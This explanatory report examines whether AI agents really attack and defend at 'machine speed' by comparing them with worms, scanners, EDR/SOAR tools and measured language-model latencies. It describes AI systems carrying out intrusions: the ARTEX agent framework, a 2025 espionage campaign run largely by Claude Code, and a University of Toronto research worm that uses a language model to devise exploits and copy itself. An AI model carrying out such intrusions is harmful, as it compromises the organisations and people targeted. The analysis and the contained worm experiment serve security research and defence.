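# AI agents in cyber attack and defence: do "machine speed" claims hold against conventional automation?

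## What does "machine speed" mean, and who claims it?

In computer security, "machine speed" means that an attack or a defence runs faster than people can follow or respond to. Security companies and officials now apply the phrase to AI agents. An agent is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that repeatedly chooses an action, runs it with software tools and reads the result before choosing the next. Attackers use agents to break into networks, and defenders use them to investigate alarms and look for flaws. But software was attacking and blocking other software within seconds long before language models existed, so a claim of machine speed means little unless the person making it says what the agent is faster than.

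Security vendors claim that attackers have started using AI to move at "machine speed", and that only AI can stop them. "Neither claim is true," Marcus Hutchins wrote in *Machine Speed is a lie*, a September 2026 essay on his site, MalwareTech. Hutchins is the researcher who in 2017 stopped WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locked files for ransom.

Hutchins accepts that attacks are getting faster, but he sees little evidence that AI is the cause. He points out that self-spreading programs have troubled the internet since 1988 and that most attacks today are already automatic. Language models are also among the slowest forms of automation, far slower than ordinary program code. AI might still speed up a small class of intrusions, mainly espionage and ransomware against companies, in which a person works by hand through the middle stage, after the first computer is compromised and before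 the damage starts. Vendors who talk of machine speed typically mean that this stage could become automatic too. Hutchins thinks a simple script could probably do it on most networks, and that attackers haven't written one because they already succeed often enough. He recommends long-standing defences: protecting stored passwords, limiting which computers can connect to each other, and letting existing software cut off a machine as soon as it shows an unmistakable sign of theft.

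This rests more on his experience, including over a decade as a threat intelligence analyst, than on measurement. He looked for a reliable benchmark that timed AI-run intrusions against human ones and found none. His remark that few attackers had adopted AI describes the summer of 2026, before the FBI's November and December alerts about criminal use of agents.

### The claims and their yardsticks

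Unit 42, the threat intelligence arm of security company Palo Alto Networks, has been more specific than most vendors. Sam Rubin, a senior vice president there, told reporters in the summer of 2026 that existing defences were not necessarily built for "these machine-speed attacks", according to CyberScoop's *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*. He described an intruder who used an agentic framework to exploit 50 applications and other weaknesses at one customer in less than ten hours. Rubin estimated that the same work would have taken at least ten days before AI.

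The comparison is with people, and it is an estimate because nobody ran the same intrusion by hand. The size of the gain depends on how the ten days are counted. They come to 240 hours around the clock, which is 24 times as long as the attack, or 80 hours if each is an eight-hour working day, which is eight times as long. Fifty applications in ten hours is about one every twelve minutes, which is quick for a person but very slow for a self-spreading program.

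Government statements tend to be vaguer. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November, warned that attackers were using ARTEX, a freely available package of agents, to "automate multiple phases of cyber intrusions at machine speed". It added that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access (control of an account with special powers) in under three hours, but did not state how long a person or an older tool would have needed. On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) did make a comparison, describing AI-enabled attacks as "significantly faster than human enabled activity". The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order directs the agency to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", as Skinner (2026) explained in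 *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

OpenAI and Anthropic backed an open letter, with more than 100 signatories, that warned of a "limited window" to defend against AI attacks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. That window is the time hospitals and companies have left to prepare, not the pace of an attack. Anthropic has also reported on a campaign it detected in September 2025, in which a group used its Claude Code agent against around thirty organisations. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, repeat Anthropic's finding that AI carried out roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the operation. That figure measures the share of the work done by AI, not its speed, and an operation that was 90 per cent automated could still take weeks.

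The phrase "machine speed" was in use by October 2025, when Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron wrote in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security) that agents "automate operations at machine speed and global scale". In the sentence before, they compared agents with "elite human hackers", but on sophistication. They argued that an agent is useful if it excels in any one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication. In June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) wrote that AI "accelerates the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats", in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*. That wording leaves unclear whether a single attack now finishes sooner or there are simply more attacks.

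Claims about defence also usually compare machine speed with human speed. In May 2026, Anne Keast-Butler, director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, announced a blueprint to "hardwire cutting-edge agentic AI into machine-speed cyber defence", according to Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years*. Patricia Titus of the vendor Abnormal AI welcomed the blueprint, saying in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Chief Urges Action as AI Reshapes Cyber Threats*, "You cannot fight machine-speed attacks with human-speed defenses." Mike Nichols, who runs the security business of the software company Elastic, likewise argues that defenders fail against the new attacks if they depend entirely on "human-scale review cycles" (Nichols (2026), *AI is Already Powering Cyber-Attacks. Can it Power Cyber Defense?*). TechRadar's opinion piece *Agentic attacks demand agentic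 defenses* goes furthest, calling for "equally agentic defenses".

Titus presents a choice between AI and people, leaving out rule-based software that locks an account within a second. In September 2026, Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

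### How an agent works, and what the older tools do

According to guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies, an agentic system consists of one or more agents. For example, a company might ask an agent to find out whether a login at three in the morning was an attack. The agent's model reads the alarm and writes a request for the account's recent logins. Ordinary software runs the request and adds the result to the model's working text. The model finds that the login came from a country where the account had never appeared, and requests the employee's travel bookings. There is a booking for that country, so the model marks the alarm as probably harmless. Nobody wrote this sequence beforehand, and a missing booking would have led to a different next step. This flexibility takes time, because the model must read and write at every turn, and each turn can start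 only after the previous one finishes.

ARTEX applies the same loop to attack. A person states a goal in ordinary language and specialised agents turn it into commands, with little human involvement after that. The framework has no model of its own. According to the FBI, it connects to outside models, including Claude, GPT and DeepSeek.

Conventional automation is security or attack software that follows rules or code written in advance, with no language model choosing its steps. Three kinds matter most for finding and attacking weak computers:

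- A **worm** copies itself from one computer to another without human help. WannaCry did so through a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. Each infected machine looked for others with the same flaw and infected them in turn.
- A **scanner** checks many computers or web pages against a fixed list of known weaknesses. It might ask ten thousand web servers which version of a program they run, and flag every server whose version has a published hole.
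- A **fuzzer** feeds software huge numbers of varied inputs to make it fail. Give a photo viewer a million slightly damaged image files, record the ones that crash it, and some of the crashes will point to flaws that an attacker could use.

Defenders and attackers both run scanners and fuzzers, and a flaw found this way is equally useful to either.

One incident can show how the main defensive tools work as a chain. An employee opens a bad attachment, and a hidden program tries to copy passwords from the laptop's memory. Endpoint detection and response (EDR), software installed on each computer, detects this and cuts the laptop off from the network. Meanwhile, a security information and event management system (SIEM) collects logs from the laptop and every other system. One of its rules raises an alert if the same account logs in from two distant countries within an hour, and a login with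 the stolen password has just triggered it. The alert starts a script in a security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) system, which locks the account, ends its open sessions and files a ticket.

A person in the security operations centre (SOC), the team that examines alerts, needs to look only then. That person first does triage, which means deciding whether the alert is real and how urgent it is. In this case, the software has already done the containment, which means stopping the intruder from going further. Many organisations do not let their software contain an intruder without permission, because acting on a false alarm can lock out a manager or stop a production line.

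In an agent, unlike in conventional automation, a language model chooses the next step. Machine learning that scores a file as suspicious is therefore conventional as long as no language model directs the work. Hutchins notes on MalwareTech that SOCs have used such methods for more than a decade. An agent can also use conventional tools. It can start a scanner, wait for it to finish and read its output, so some of the speed that an observer sees in an agent's attack may come from an ordinary program. The FBI's December notice lists bursts of network traffic and many requests in quick succession among the signs of AI-enabled attack, but a plain script produces those as well. Two other signs on the list, quick changes to failed requests and use of freshly discovered passwords, fit an agent better.

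### Four quantities under one word

"Speed" in these claims can mean any of four quantities. Delay per action is how long the system takes to complete one step. Throughput is the number of actions or targets it handles per unit of time, counting everything that runs in parallel. Wall-clock time is the time from the start to a goal, such as control of a network. The fourth is the time until the other side responds, which the attacker does not set.

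A laundrette shows how far the first two can diverge. One wash takes an hour, which is slow. A laundrette with sixty machines, started a minute apart, still turns out a clean load every minute:

throughput = items running in parallel ÷ time per item = 60 ÷ 60 minutes = 1 per minute

The other fifty-nine machines don't help a customer with a single shirt, who still waits the full hour. If the shirt then needs drying and ironing, the customer waits for each in turn.

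Running more copies of an agent speeds up only work that can be divided, such as searching many computers for the one that holds a useful password. In a hypothetical case, an agent that needs 20 seconds for each action is slow for software, but a thousand copies together carry out 50 actions a second. If a goal takes 300 steps and each depends on the last, however, it takes 100 minutes whether one agent or a thousand work on it. A person who spends two minutes on each step would take ten hours. The number of steps matters as much as the time each one takes, so an agent that tries enough approaches that fail can finish later than a slower person who knows which steps to take.

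Mittelsteadt and colleagues distinguish speed from scale. They use speed to mean shortening each phase of an operation, above all preparation, since studying a well-defended target and building tools for it currently takes months. They use scale to mean pursuing thousands of targets at once. Both are forecasts of what agents could do. The distinction is useful because the two call for different defences. Shorter intrusions require a quicker response to each alert, but a thousand simultaneous intrusions could overwhelm even a team that can respond quickly to any one of them.

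The fourth quantity compares the attacker's time with the defender's, which includes noticing the intrusion, triaging it, deciding what to do and containing it. The same three-hour intrusion can be too fast for a company that reads its alerts the next morning, but not for one that isolates the affected machines in ten minutes.

The FBI's November alert combines three of the four meanings. It describes operations against several targets at the same time, which is throughput, and privileged access in under three hours, which is wall-clock time. It also covers the time defenders have to respond. In a passage that Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted, the alert says ARTEX makes enough noise on a network that it may set off alerts, but leaves little time for a "coordinated defender response". If that is right, detecting the attack is less of a problem than getting people to agree and act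 in time.

### Why a person is the wrong yardstick for a worm

Comparing agents with people therefore requires different evidence from comparing them with conventional automation. Rubin's comparison of ten hours with ten days applies only to the first. Conventional automation is also faster than people at the work it can do, often by a wide margin. For example, the number of machines infected by the SQL Slammer worm of 2003 doubled every 8.5 seconds. Evidence that an agent is faster than a person therefore doesn't show whether it is faster than conventional automation.

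The second comparison also requires that the two do the same job. A worm repeats one method on every machine it reaches, so, as Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out, a single patch or shared description of the attack can stop every copy. An agent that adapts at each step may get into a network where the worm finds nothing to exploit. That advantage is better described as ability than as speed, since the worm would never get in.

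Hutchins and the vendors disagree about whether the hand-worked stage of an intrusion needs judgement. If it does, agents automate work that only people could do before, and it makes sense to compare them with people at that stage. If the routes through most networks are as alike as Hutchins believes, a script could do the same work in less time, and the language model adds delay. His belief comes from long experience with attackers' own systems, but he has to explain why such scripts are scarce. He attributes this to a lack of need, though they would also be scarce if they were harder to write than he supposes.

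In December, the FBI compared attackers' speed with that of people and recommended automating core containment steps, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating affected systems, and having staff review them afterwards. EDR and SOAR products can do this without a language model. A defender who hears only that attackers are faster than people may overlook that option and conclude that the answer is to buy an agent. However, EDR and SOAR products act only when something triggers a rule, and an attacker who adapts may avoid the behaviour the rule was written to catch. How much an agent could add to a well-configured defence depends on how often that happens.

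## How fast were automated attacks before language models?

In January 2003, a worm called Slammer infected more than 90 per cent of the computers vulnerable to it within ten minutes. By 2014, one computer with a fast enough connection could check every public internet address for a given type of service in less than five minutes.

### Four outbreaks and their speed

Most of what researchers know about the speed of worms comes from network telescopes, which are large blocks of unused internet addresses. Because the addresses are unused, almost all the traffic they receive comes from scanners, worms, misconfigured machines or the side effects of attacks. A worm that picks addresses at random hits a telescope in proportion to the telescope's size, so researchers can estimate how fast the worm is scanning the whole internet.

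Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, monitored about one internet address in 16,000 when Slammer attacked Microsoft's database software. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, had a better view of Code Red, which attacked Microsoft web servers, because one of their networks covered 1/256th of all addresses. But their university blocked the worm's traffic partway through the day to relieve congestion, and they had only samples after that. Antonakakis, April and colleagues, in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, monitored 4.7 million addresses to follow Mirai, a worm that took over home routers, cameras and video recorders. Researchers had no such monitoring in 1988, when the student Robert Morris released the first worm to cause widespread damage, so MalwareTech's figure for its reach is best treated as a rough estimate.

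| Worm | Start | Computers infected | Time taken | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | 2 November 1988 | about 10% of the internet | under 24 hours | MalwareTech |
| Code Red | 19 July 2001 | 359,104 | about 13 hours | Moore and Shannon |
| Slammer | 25 January 2003 | at least 75,000 | over 90% of vulnerable computers in 10 minutes | Moore and colleagues |
| Mirai | 1 August 2016 | 11,000, rising to 64,500 | 10 minutes, then 20 hours | Antonakakis and colleagues |

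According to Moore, Shannon and Brown in *Code-Red*, the Morris worm had been loose for about six and a half hours before Andy Sudduth of Harvard posted the warning that "There may be a virus loose on the Internet". The worm ran on Sun and VAX machines and used up their resources until they stopped working. Many sites set up filters against Slammer within an hour, but even the earliest came long after the worm had infected almost every computer it could. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms had to be automatic. More than twenty years later, vendors make much the same argument about AI.

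The other three worms differed mainly in what limited their speed. A machine infected with Code Red had to wait for each address it contacted to answer or for the attempt to time out. It made 99 attempts at once but sent only about 11 probes a second. The number of infected machines took about 37 minutes to double.

The Slammer worm fit in a single packet, the unit in which data crosses the internet, and did not need a reply from its target. Early on, infected machines sent an average of about 4,000 packets a second, and the fastest that Moore and colleagues observed sent 26,000. Network capacity limited this rate, and the worm's own traffic soon filled the network.

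Mirai needed a reply from a device before it could try to guess the login from a fixed list of 62. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that it grew slowly because of this guessing, the weak devices it infected, or servers that couldn't install the malware fast enough. They put its initial doubling time at 75 minutes, but the worm took most of a day to go from 11,000 devices to 64,500. At the initial rate, that would have taken a little over three hours.

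### Why a worm's growth explodes and then stops

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described the spread of a random-scanning worm with an equation long used for epidemics. Let *a* be the share of vulnerable computers that the worm has already infected. Let *K* be the number of new victims that one infected computer finds per hour at the start, when almost every vulnerable computer is still clean. The share then grows at the rate

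da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

The first part, K × a, is the rate at which the infected computers find vulnerable ones. The last part, 1 − a, is the proportion of those finds that are not already infected. At the beginning it is close to 1, so growth is exponential: twice as many infected computers find twice as many victims. Once the worm has half of the vulnerable computers, every second find is wasted, and at 90 per cent only one in ten is new. The solution is the S-shaped logistic curve,

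a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

where *t* is the time and *T* is the moment at which the worm has infected half of its possible victims.

Staniford and colleagues fitted this curve to the hourly number of Code Red probes that reached one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service, and got a reasonable match with K at 1.8 per hour. The model assumes that every infected computer scans equally fast and picks its targets at random, and that nobody repairs anything during the outbreak. The assumption about repairs is the first to fail. Moore and Shannon found that the real curve departed from the model near the top because owners were repairing or disconnecting machines, and because the worm's author had programmed it to stop spreading at midnight.

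*K* depends on how fast each infected machine scans and how many vulnerable machines there are to find. When Code Red became active again on 1 August, its code was the same, but *K* had fallen to about 0.7. Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable servers in 11 days. The number of vulnerable servers may have fallen by less than that, since Moore, Shannon and Brown counted about 275,000 infected addresses that day, compared with 359,000 in July.

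For Slammer, the early part of the curve is easy to work out by hand. In their first report on the outbreak, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, put the doubling time in the first minute at 8.5 seconds, give or take one. Starting from a single computer:

- 16 doublings give 2^16 = 65,536 computers, and 16.2 give about 75,000
- 16.2 × 8.5 seconds ≈ 138 seconds, or 2.3 minutes

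The worm actually took about ten minutes to reach 90 per cent of vulnerable computers, and most of the delay came from congestion. Saturation explains little of it, because a logistic curve with the same initial doubling time reaches 90 per cent in about 2.7 minutes. If 75,000 machines had each kept up the early average of 4,000 packets a second, they would have sent 300 million a second in total, but the measured peak, after about three minutes, was a little over 55 million. Copies of the worm were competing for the same connections, and some networks had shut down under the load.

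The 8.5-second figure is also inexact. Moore and colleagues treated it as equivalent to each infected computer finding seven victims a minute, and 60 divided by 7 is about 8.5. In the continuous model, however, the doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by K, or about 6 seconds. The calculation would then give 1.6 minutes, and congestion would account for even more of the delay.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

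The model doesn't cover worms spreading behind firewalls on private company networks, and network telescopes can't detect this spread either. This makes the two best-known worms of 2017 harder to compare with Slammer.

WannaCry, which appeared in May, spread both between and within networks. Hutchins estimates that it reached between 3 and 16 million computers in total, although it encrypted the files on only a couple of hundred thousand because he triggered its kill switch, a built-in check that stopped the encryption. The worm kept copying itself and still turns up in internet traffic today. The estimate of its reach is very uncertain, and because it covers the worm's whole life, it can't be used to work out how fast WannaCry spread.

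NotPetya followed in June. It started from a tampered update to a Ukrainian accounting program and then spread mainly inside the networks of companies that used the program, so its reach depended on how those networks were connected. Outsiders could observe little of this, so its speed is much less certain than Slammer's. It is still relevant to the comparison with agents because code written in advance moved it from one computer to the next, using stolen passwords as well as software flaws. Attackers usually do that part of an intrusion by hand.

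### How fast one machine can scan the internet

A worm gets its speed from the machines it has infected, but a scanner can be fast from a single server. *ZMap* (Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman, 2013) introduced a free scanner that probes every public address in IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems, which has about 4.3 billion possible addresses. On an ordinary server with a one-gigabit connection, ZMap took 44 minutes to check every public address for one port, the numbered channel that a type of service normally uses, and found about 98 per cent of the computers that were listening. It was some 1,300 times as fast as Nmap, a widely used general-purpose scanner, on Nmap's most aggressive default settings. *Zippier ZMap* (Adrian, Durumeric and colleagues, 2014) brought the time down to 4.5 minutes on a ten-gigabit connection, at almost 15 million probes a second.

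While an agent spends 20 seconds on a single action, even the 2013 version of ZMap can send 28 million probes. But a probe usually achieves much less than an agent's action, because it shows only that something answered. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) points out that ZMap on its own finds potential services, and that most work needs a second, slower scan to establish what is running there.

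Attackers could also add new flaws to their scans quickly. Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software, became public on 10 December 2021. According to *The Race to the Vulnerable* (2022), monitors in Europe detected the first scans for it that same day, and monitors in the United States detected them the evening before. Some of the scanning came from harmless sources, and activity peaked only about a week later. Still, someone had written a working scan by the day of disclosure, almost a year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The number of machines involved in scanning for the flaw and exploiting it was still growing three years later, according to *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* (2026).

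### The background noise

Any computer on the public internet receives this traffic all the time. For *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* (2026), Kempen, Mok and colleagues rented 336 machines from five cloud providers in April 2025 and set them never to reply. The machines logged about 5.7 million packets a day in total, or about 17,000 each, one every five seconds.

Hutchins gives a much higher figure, estimating that an empty web server listening on a few common ports would see hundreds of thousands of automated hacking attempts a day. Part of the gap is probably because the machines that Kempen and colleagues used didn't respond. A password-guessing program will make many attempts on a server that responds, but there is no reason for it to keep trying one that doesn't.

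*Have you SYN me?* (Griffioen, Koursiounis and colleagues, 2024) reports a 30-fold increase in scanning over ten years. *Analyzing Unsolicited Internet Traffic* (2026) reports a rise from 11 million packets a day in 2015 to 345 million in 2024. Those figures end before September 2025, when Anthropic detected attackers using its Claude Code agent, so agents of that kind are unlikely to explain the growth.

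More scanning does not necessarily mean more attacks. Durumeric and colleagues traced 35 per cent of internet-wide scan packets sent over TCP, the protocol behind most web and login traffic, to the scanning tool ZMap in early 2024. Most ZMap traffic came from security companies and cloud providers. The largest source by far was Google's cloud, where the main user was Palo Alto Networks, the parent of Unit 42, which scans for systems that its customers have left exposed. A company that reports millions of "attacks" a day may be counting scans by security companies.

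Some of the remaining traffic seems to come from old automation that nobody has switched off. In *Merit Network Telescope*, Ismail, Hammad and colleagues (2025) sampled one hour of traffic a week throughout 2024. The port for Telnet, an old remote-login service and Mirai's original target, received about four times as many packets as any other. Ismail and colleagues say Telnet's lead needs further study, but it fits Hutchins' description of this traffic as the remnants of automated attacks on the easiest targets. Kempen and colleagues describe a longer-term shift from worms that spread indiscriminately to scans aimed at particular services.

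### What the speed depended on

Slammer was so fast partly because it sent the same packet to one address after another without checking whether each attempt had worked. Only about one address in 57,000 belonged to a computer it could infect (75,000 out of 4.3 billion). That was enough for a worm that could spread through any vulnerable computer, but the same method would not get an attacker into one particular company that had installed the patch.

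Microsoft had patched the flaw each worm exploited, six months before the Slammer outbreak and 23 days before Code Red's. Each worm relied on a single flaw and on tens or hundreds of thousands of computers that were still unpatched. A worm of the same design spreads more slowly when fewer computers are vulnerable, as Code Red did in August.

Code Red also showed how poorly fixed code handles its author's mistakes and situations the author did not foresee. In the first version, released on 12 July, every infected machine worked through the same lists of addresses, so machines kept attacking computers that others had already tried. The worm could not correct this, and it spread slowly until someone released a new version a week later. The new version attacked printers, routers and modems as well as web servers, and although it could not infect these devices, it crashed many of them. It was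 also meant to flood the White House website with traffic, but its author had used the site's numerical address instead of its name, which made that part of the attack easy to defeat.

Each copy of Mirai spread within minutes or hours, but programmers had to write any new method of infection. Mirai's author published the source code at the end of September 2016, and competing groups produced dozens of variants. The original had levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 infected devices. In late November, almost four months after the first outbreak, one group added an exploit for a flaw in home routers, and the total briefly reached 600,000. It then fell again, probably in part because Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers.

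Programmers can build in more than one method from the start. Nimda, a worm of September 2001, had at least five ways to spread. Emotet, which had infected 1.6 million computers before its takedown in January 2021, spread without relying on software flaws. It stole people's email and, in later versions, replied to messages they had left unanswered, so that the malware arrived in the middle of a real conversation. Emotet did this without a language model, but its programmers had to think of the trick first. If every method in the code fails against a particular computer, the program can only repeat them or move on to another target. An agent, including the language model inside an experimental worm, can try to work out a new one.

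## How fast can a language-model agent act and spread?

A language-model agent takes time to work out a new method because the model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The agent has to write at least a command before each action, and often some reasoning first, so an operation with hundreds of actions requires a lot of text.

### Where the time goes

In each turn of the loop, the model reads any new text, usually the output of the last command. This is quick because it can process all the text at once. It then writes its reasoning and the next request one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. A tool then carries out the request while the model waits.

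An agent's steps can't easily overlap. *SPORK* (2026), a paper on making agents faster, explains that the tool can't start until the model has finished writing the request, and the model can't continue until it has the result. Software can prepare a script's next step early because the script lists its steps in advance, but an agent's next step doesn't exist until the model has written it.

For *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) timed each part of an agent's work. They ran the Claude Code agent on two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and gave it five sets of tasks ranging from programming to web research. The model accounted for 71 to 98 per cent of the running time and the tools for the rest. Writing took 91 to 98.6 per cent of the model's share, and so at least about 65 per cent of the total time in every test (0.71 × 0.91). Reading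 took little time because the server stored its earlier work on the conversation, so the model processed only what had arrived since the previous turn.

Other agents spend far longer reading their prompts. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) examined agents that operate a desktop computer and found that reading took up most of the time in their planning calls, because every prompt repeated the history of all earlier steps.

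The model's share of an agent's running time depends on the task. In *JS²* (2026), the model took 99.9 per cent of the time on a set of programming problems but only 60 to 72 per cent in web searches, where the agent had to wait for pages to load. *AgentCgroup* (2026) put the model's share at 40 to 45 per cent for coding agents, because starting the agent and its software environment took another 31 to 48 per cent. Occasional slow tool calls also add delay. In a web-browsing test in *SPORK*, half of the tool calls finished within 1.2 seconds, but one in twenty took 70 seconds or longer.

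These were office, research and programming tasks, not attacks. The closest to an attack is probably Terminal-Bench, one of the task sets Yuan and colleagues used, in which an agent works through a command line much as an intruder would. Tools took up to 17.6 per cent of the time on Terminal-Bench. An attack that has to wait for long scans would spend more of its time on tools.

Mistakes can add more delay than any of this. In one of the data-analysis task sets, Yuan and colleagues ran a model with its reasoning switched off. It made 2,757 attempts to edit files, of which 95 per cent failed, and its longest run lasted 786 turns. With reasoning switched on, the same model averaged 18 turns per task instead of 109, so the extra text it wrote at each turn probably saved time overall. Failed commands also leave error messages in the conversation, which stay in the model's input for every later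 turn.

### Three hundred calls at current speeds

Suppose an operation needs 300 model calls, and the model writes 500 tokens in each, somewhat less than a page of text. At 100 tokens per second:

300 × 500 ÷ 100 = 1,500 seconds = 25 minutes

This is only the writing. No tool has run yet, and the model has not read any of the results.

Most leading models run slightly slower than 100 tokens per second. The speeds below come from the *LLM Leaderboard* by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company that measures speed by sending test requests to each model. Where the table gives a range, the speed varied with how much reasoning the tester asked for.

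| Model | Tokens per second | Time to write 150,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58–79 | 32–43 minutes |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 83 | 30 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79–97 | 26–32 minutes |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 74–78 | 32–34 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 176 | 14 minutes |
| K2 Horizon 375B | 681 | 4 minutes |
| Celeris-1 | 1,663 | 90 seconds |

On 3 November 2026, Artificial Analysis began including the wait for the first token in its output speed figures, which still leave out the time that tools take, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. Measured this way, GPT-6 Astra produces only 45 to 49 tokens per second, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

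How much a model writes can matter more than how fast it writes. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and 500 tokens may cover only a small part of it. GPT-6 Astra starts its answer after about 3 seconds at its lowest reasoning setting and about 200 at its highest. Over 300 calls, those waits would add up to 15 minutes at the lowest setting and almost 17 hours at the highest. Most steps in a real operation wouldn't need that much thought, and the difference across whole tasks is smaller. Artificial Analysis measured an average of 3.1 minutes per task at the lowest setting and 19.2 at the highest. The model's score on the Artificial Analysis intelligence index was 43 at the lowest setting and 57 at the highest.

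Very fast models tend to be weaker. In a later edition of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, Beam 1.0 averages 1.9 minutes per task and scores 18, while Alibaba's Qwen4 Max takes 27.4 minutes and scores 43. An attacker who picks the faster model may lose the saved time to failed attempts.

Compiled code, a program already translated into processor instructions, can act without first generating text. In the five seconds that one 500-token model call takes, a typical machine infected with Slammer sent 20,000 packets, each a complete attack. In 25 minutes, the fastest version of ZMap could have checked every IPv4 address five times.

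Hutchins makes the same contrast on MalwareTech, saying that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems while ChatGPT was answering "hello". He puts the speed of leading models at 30 to 400 tokens per second, and estimates that one would need between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes to triage attack data as long as his article. That probably overstates the delay, because he applies models' writing speed to text that the model would mostly read. The agents that Yuan and colleagues tested read an average of 1.5 to 7.3 new tokens for each token they wrote, but reading took less than a tenth of the model's time. Hutchins's estimate would be about right if the model's reasoning were as long as the article.

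### What narrows the gap

The speeds in the table are not a fixed limit. According to *Inside AI's Need for Speed*, OpenAI and the chip company Cerebras have previewed a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, about 11 times as fast as OpenAI's ordinary service. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises a fast mode with up to 2.5 times the normal speed at twice the price.

But faster writing shortens only the model's part of the work. If the model accounts for a share *m* of the running time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole operation becomes faster by a factor of

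1 ÷ ((1 − m) + m/s)

An agent gains less from a faster model the more it relies on slow tools. With an elevenfold gain in model speed, the operation would finish 2.8 times as fast if the model had been taking 71 per cent of the time, and about 9 times as fast if it had been taking 98 per cent, the shares that Yuan and colleagues measured.

An agent can also hand over the repetitive work. Suppose a company wants to know which of its 10,000 servers run an outdated program. If an agent examined them one at a time, with a five-second model call for each, the calls alone would take almost 14 hours. The agent could instead spend five seconds writing a command that starts a scanner, which would then check all 10,000 at its own speed. If 20 of the results were unclear and needed one call each, they would add 100 seconds. The model's delay counts only where someone or something has to make a decision:

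total time ≈ number of decisions × time per decision + time the tools take

The agents in the tests often worked this way. On one set of data-analysis tasks, Yuan and colleagues found that more than a third of the shell commands issued by the model Qwen launched Python, which suggests that it was putting much of the work into scripts. A model can also request several tools in a single response, so it doesn't need a separate model call for each one. A high rate of network requests, like the one Anthropic reported for the 2025 espionage campaign, therefore doesn't show how quickly the model was making decisions.

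A ZMap scan takes as long when an agent starts it as when a person does. The agent saves time before and after the scan, when a person would have to choose the target, read the output and decide what to do with it. An agent saves much less time if it has to make a new decision for every target, because it can't hand the work to a script.

Running many agents in parallel raises throughput, but each agent needs computing power. Yuan and colleagues ran increasing numbers of agents on the same model server. With up to 15 agents at once, the model wrote about 30 tokens per second for each request, and with up to 25 it wrote only 10. If every agent had been writing at once, the total would have fallen from about 450 tokens per second to 260. The server had run out of memory for the agents' stored conversations, so the model repeatedly reprocessed old text, which slowed the writing for every agent.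 *JS²* describes a similar change, in which waiting in a queue for the model replaces writing as the main delay as the number of agents grows.

If an attacker runs an open-weight model on a few owned or stolen processors, the agents will slow one another down. An attacker who rents a commercial model leaves this problem to the provider, which can spread the work over many servers. Copies of the Slammer worm competed with one another only for network capacity.

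### A worm that devises its own attacks

Worms are the fastest form of conventional automation. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), most of them at the University of Toronto, built a worm that instead uses a language model to devise an attack for each machine it encounters. They tested it on an isolated network. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* reports how far it spread and how long it took.

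The network had 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows computers of various ages and simulated connected devices. The researchers had planted at least one weakness in each. Some were well-known software flaws, and others were mistakes such as default passwords. The worm started from a single machine and ran for seven days without human help. The researchers repeated the test 15 times, using an open-weight model from 2025 small enough to run on one graphics processor.

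| Stage | Attempts that got this far | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attack begun | 954 | |
| Right weakness identified | 785 | 82% |
| Administrator control gained | 346 | 44% |
| New copy running | 306 | 88% |

The 44 per cent success rate covers only attempts in which the worm had already found the right weakness. Of all 954 attempts, 36 per cent gave the worm control of the machine. On average, the worm gained control of 23.1 machines per run and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network. It took about five days to reach half the machines.

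The Toronto worm averaged about one new copy every eight hours. To grow from one infected machine to 16, a worm has to double four times, which took Slammer about 34 seconds at its initial rate and would have taken Code Red about two and a half hours. The Toronto worm took more than 12,000 times as long as Slammer and almost 50 times as long as Code Red, even though its targets were easier to find. Every machine on its network was vulnerable, whereas Slammer had to find roughly one vulnerable computer among every 57,000 addresses.

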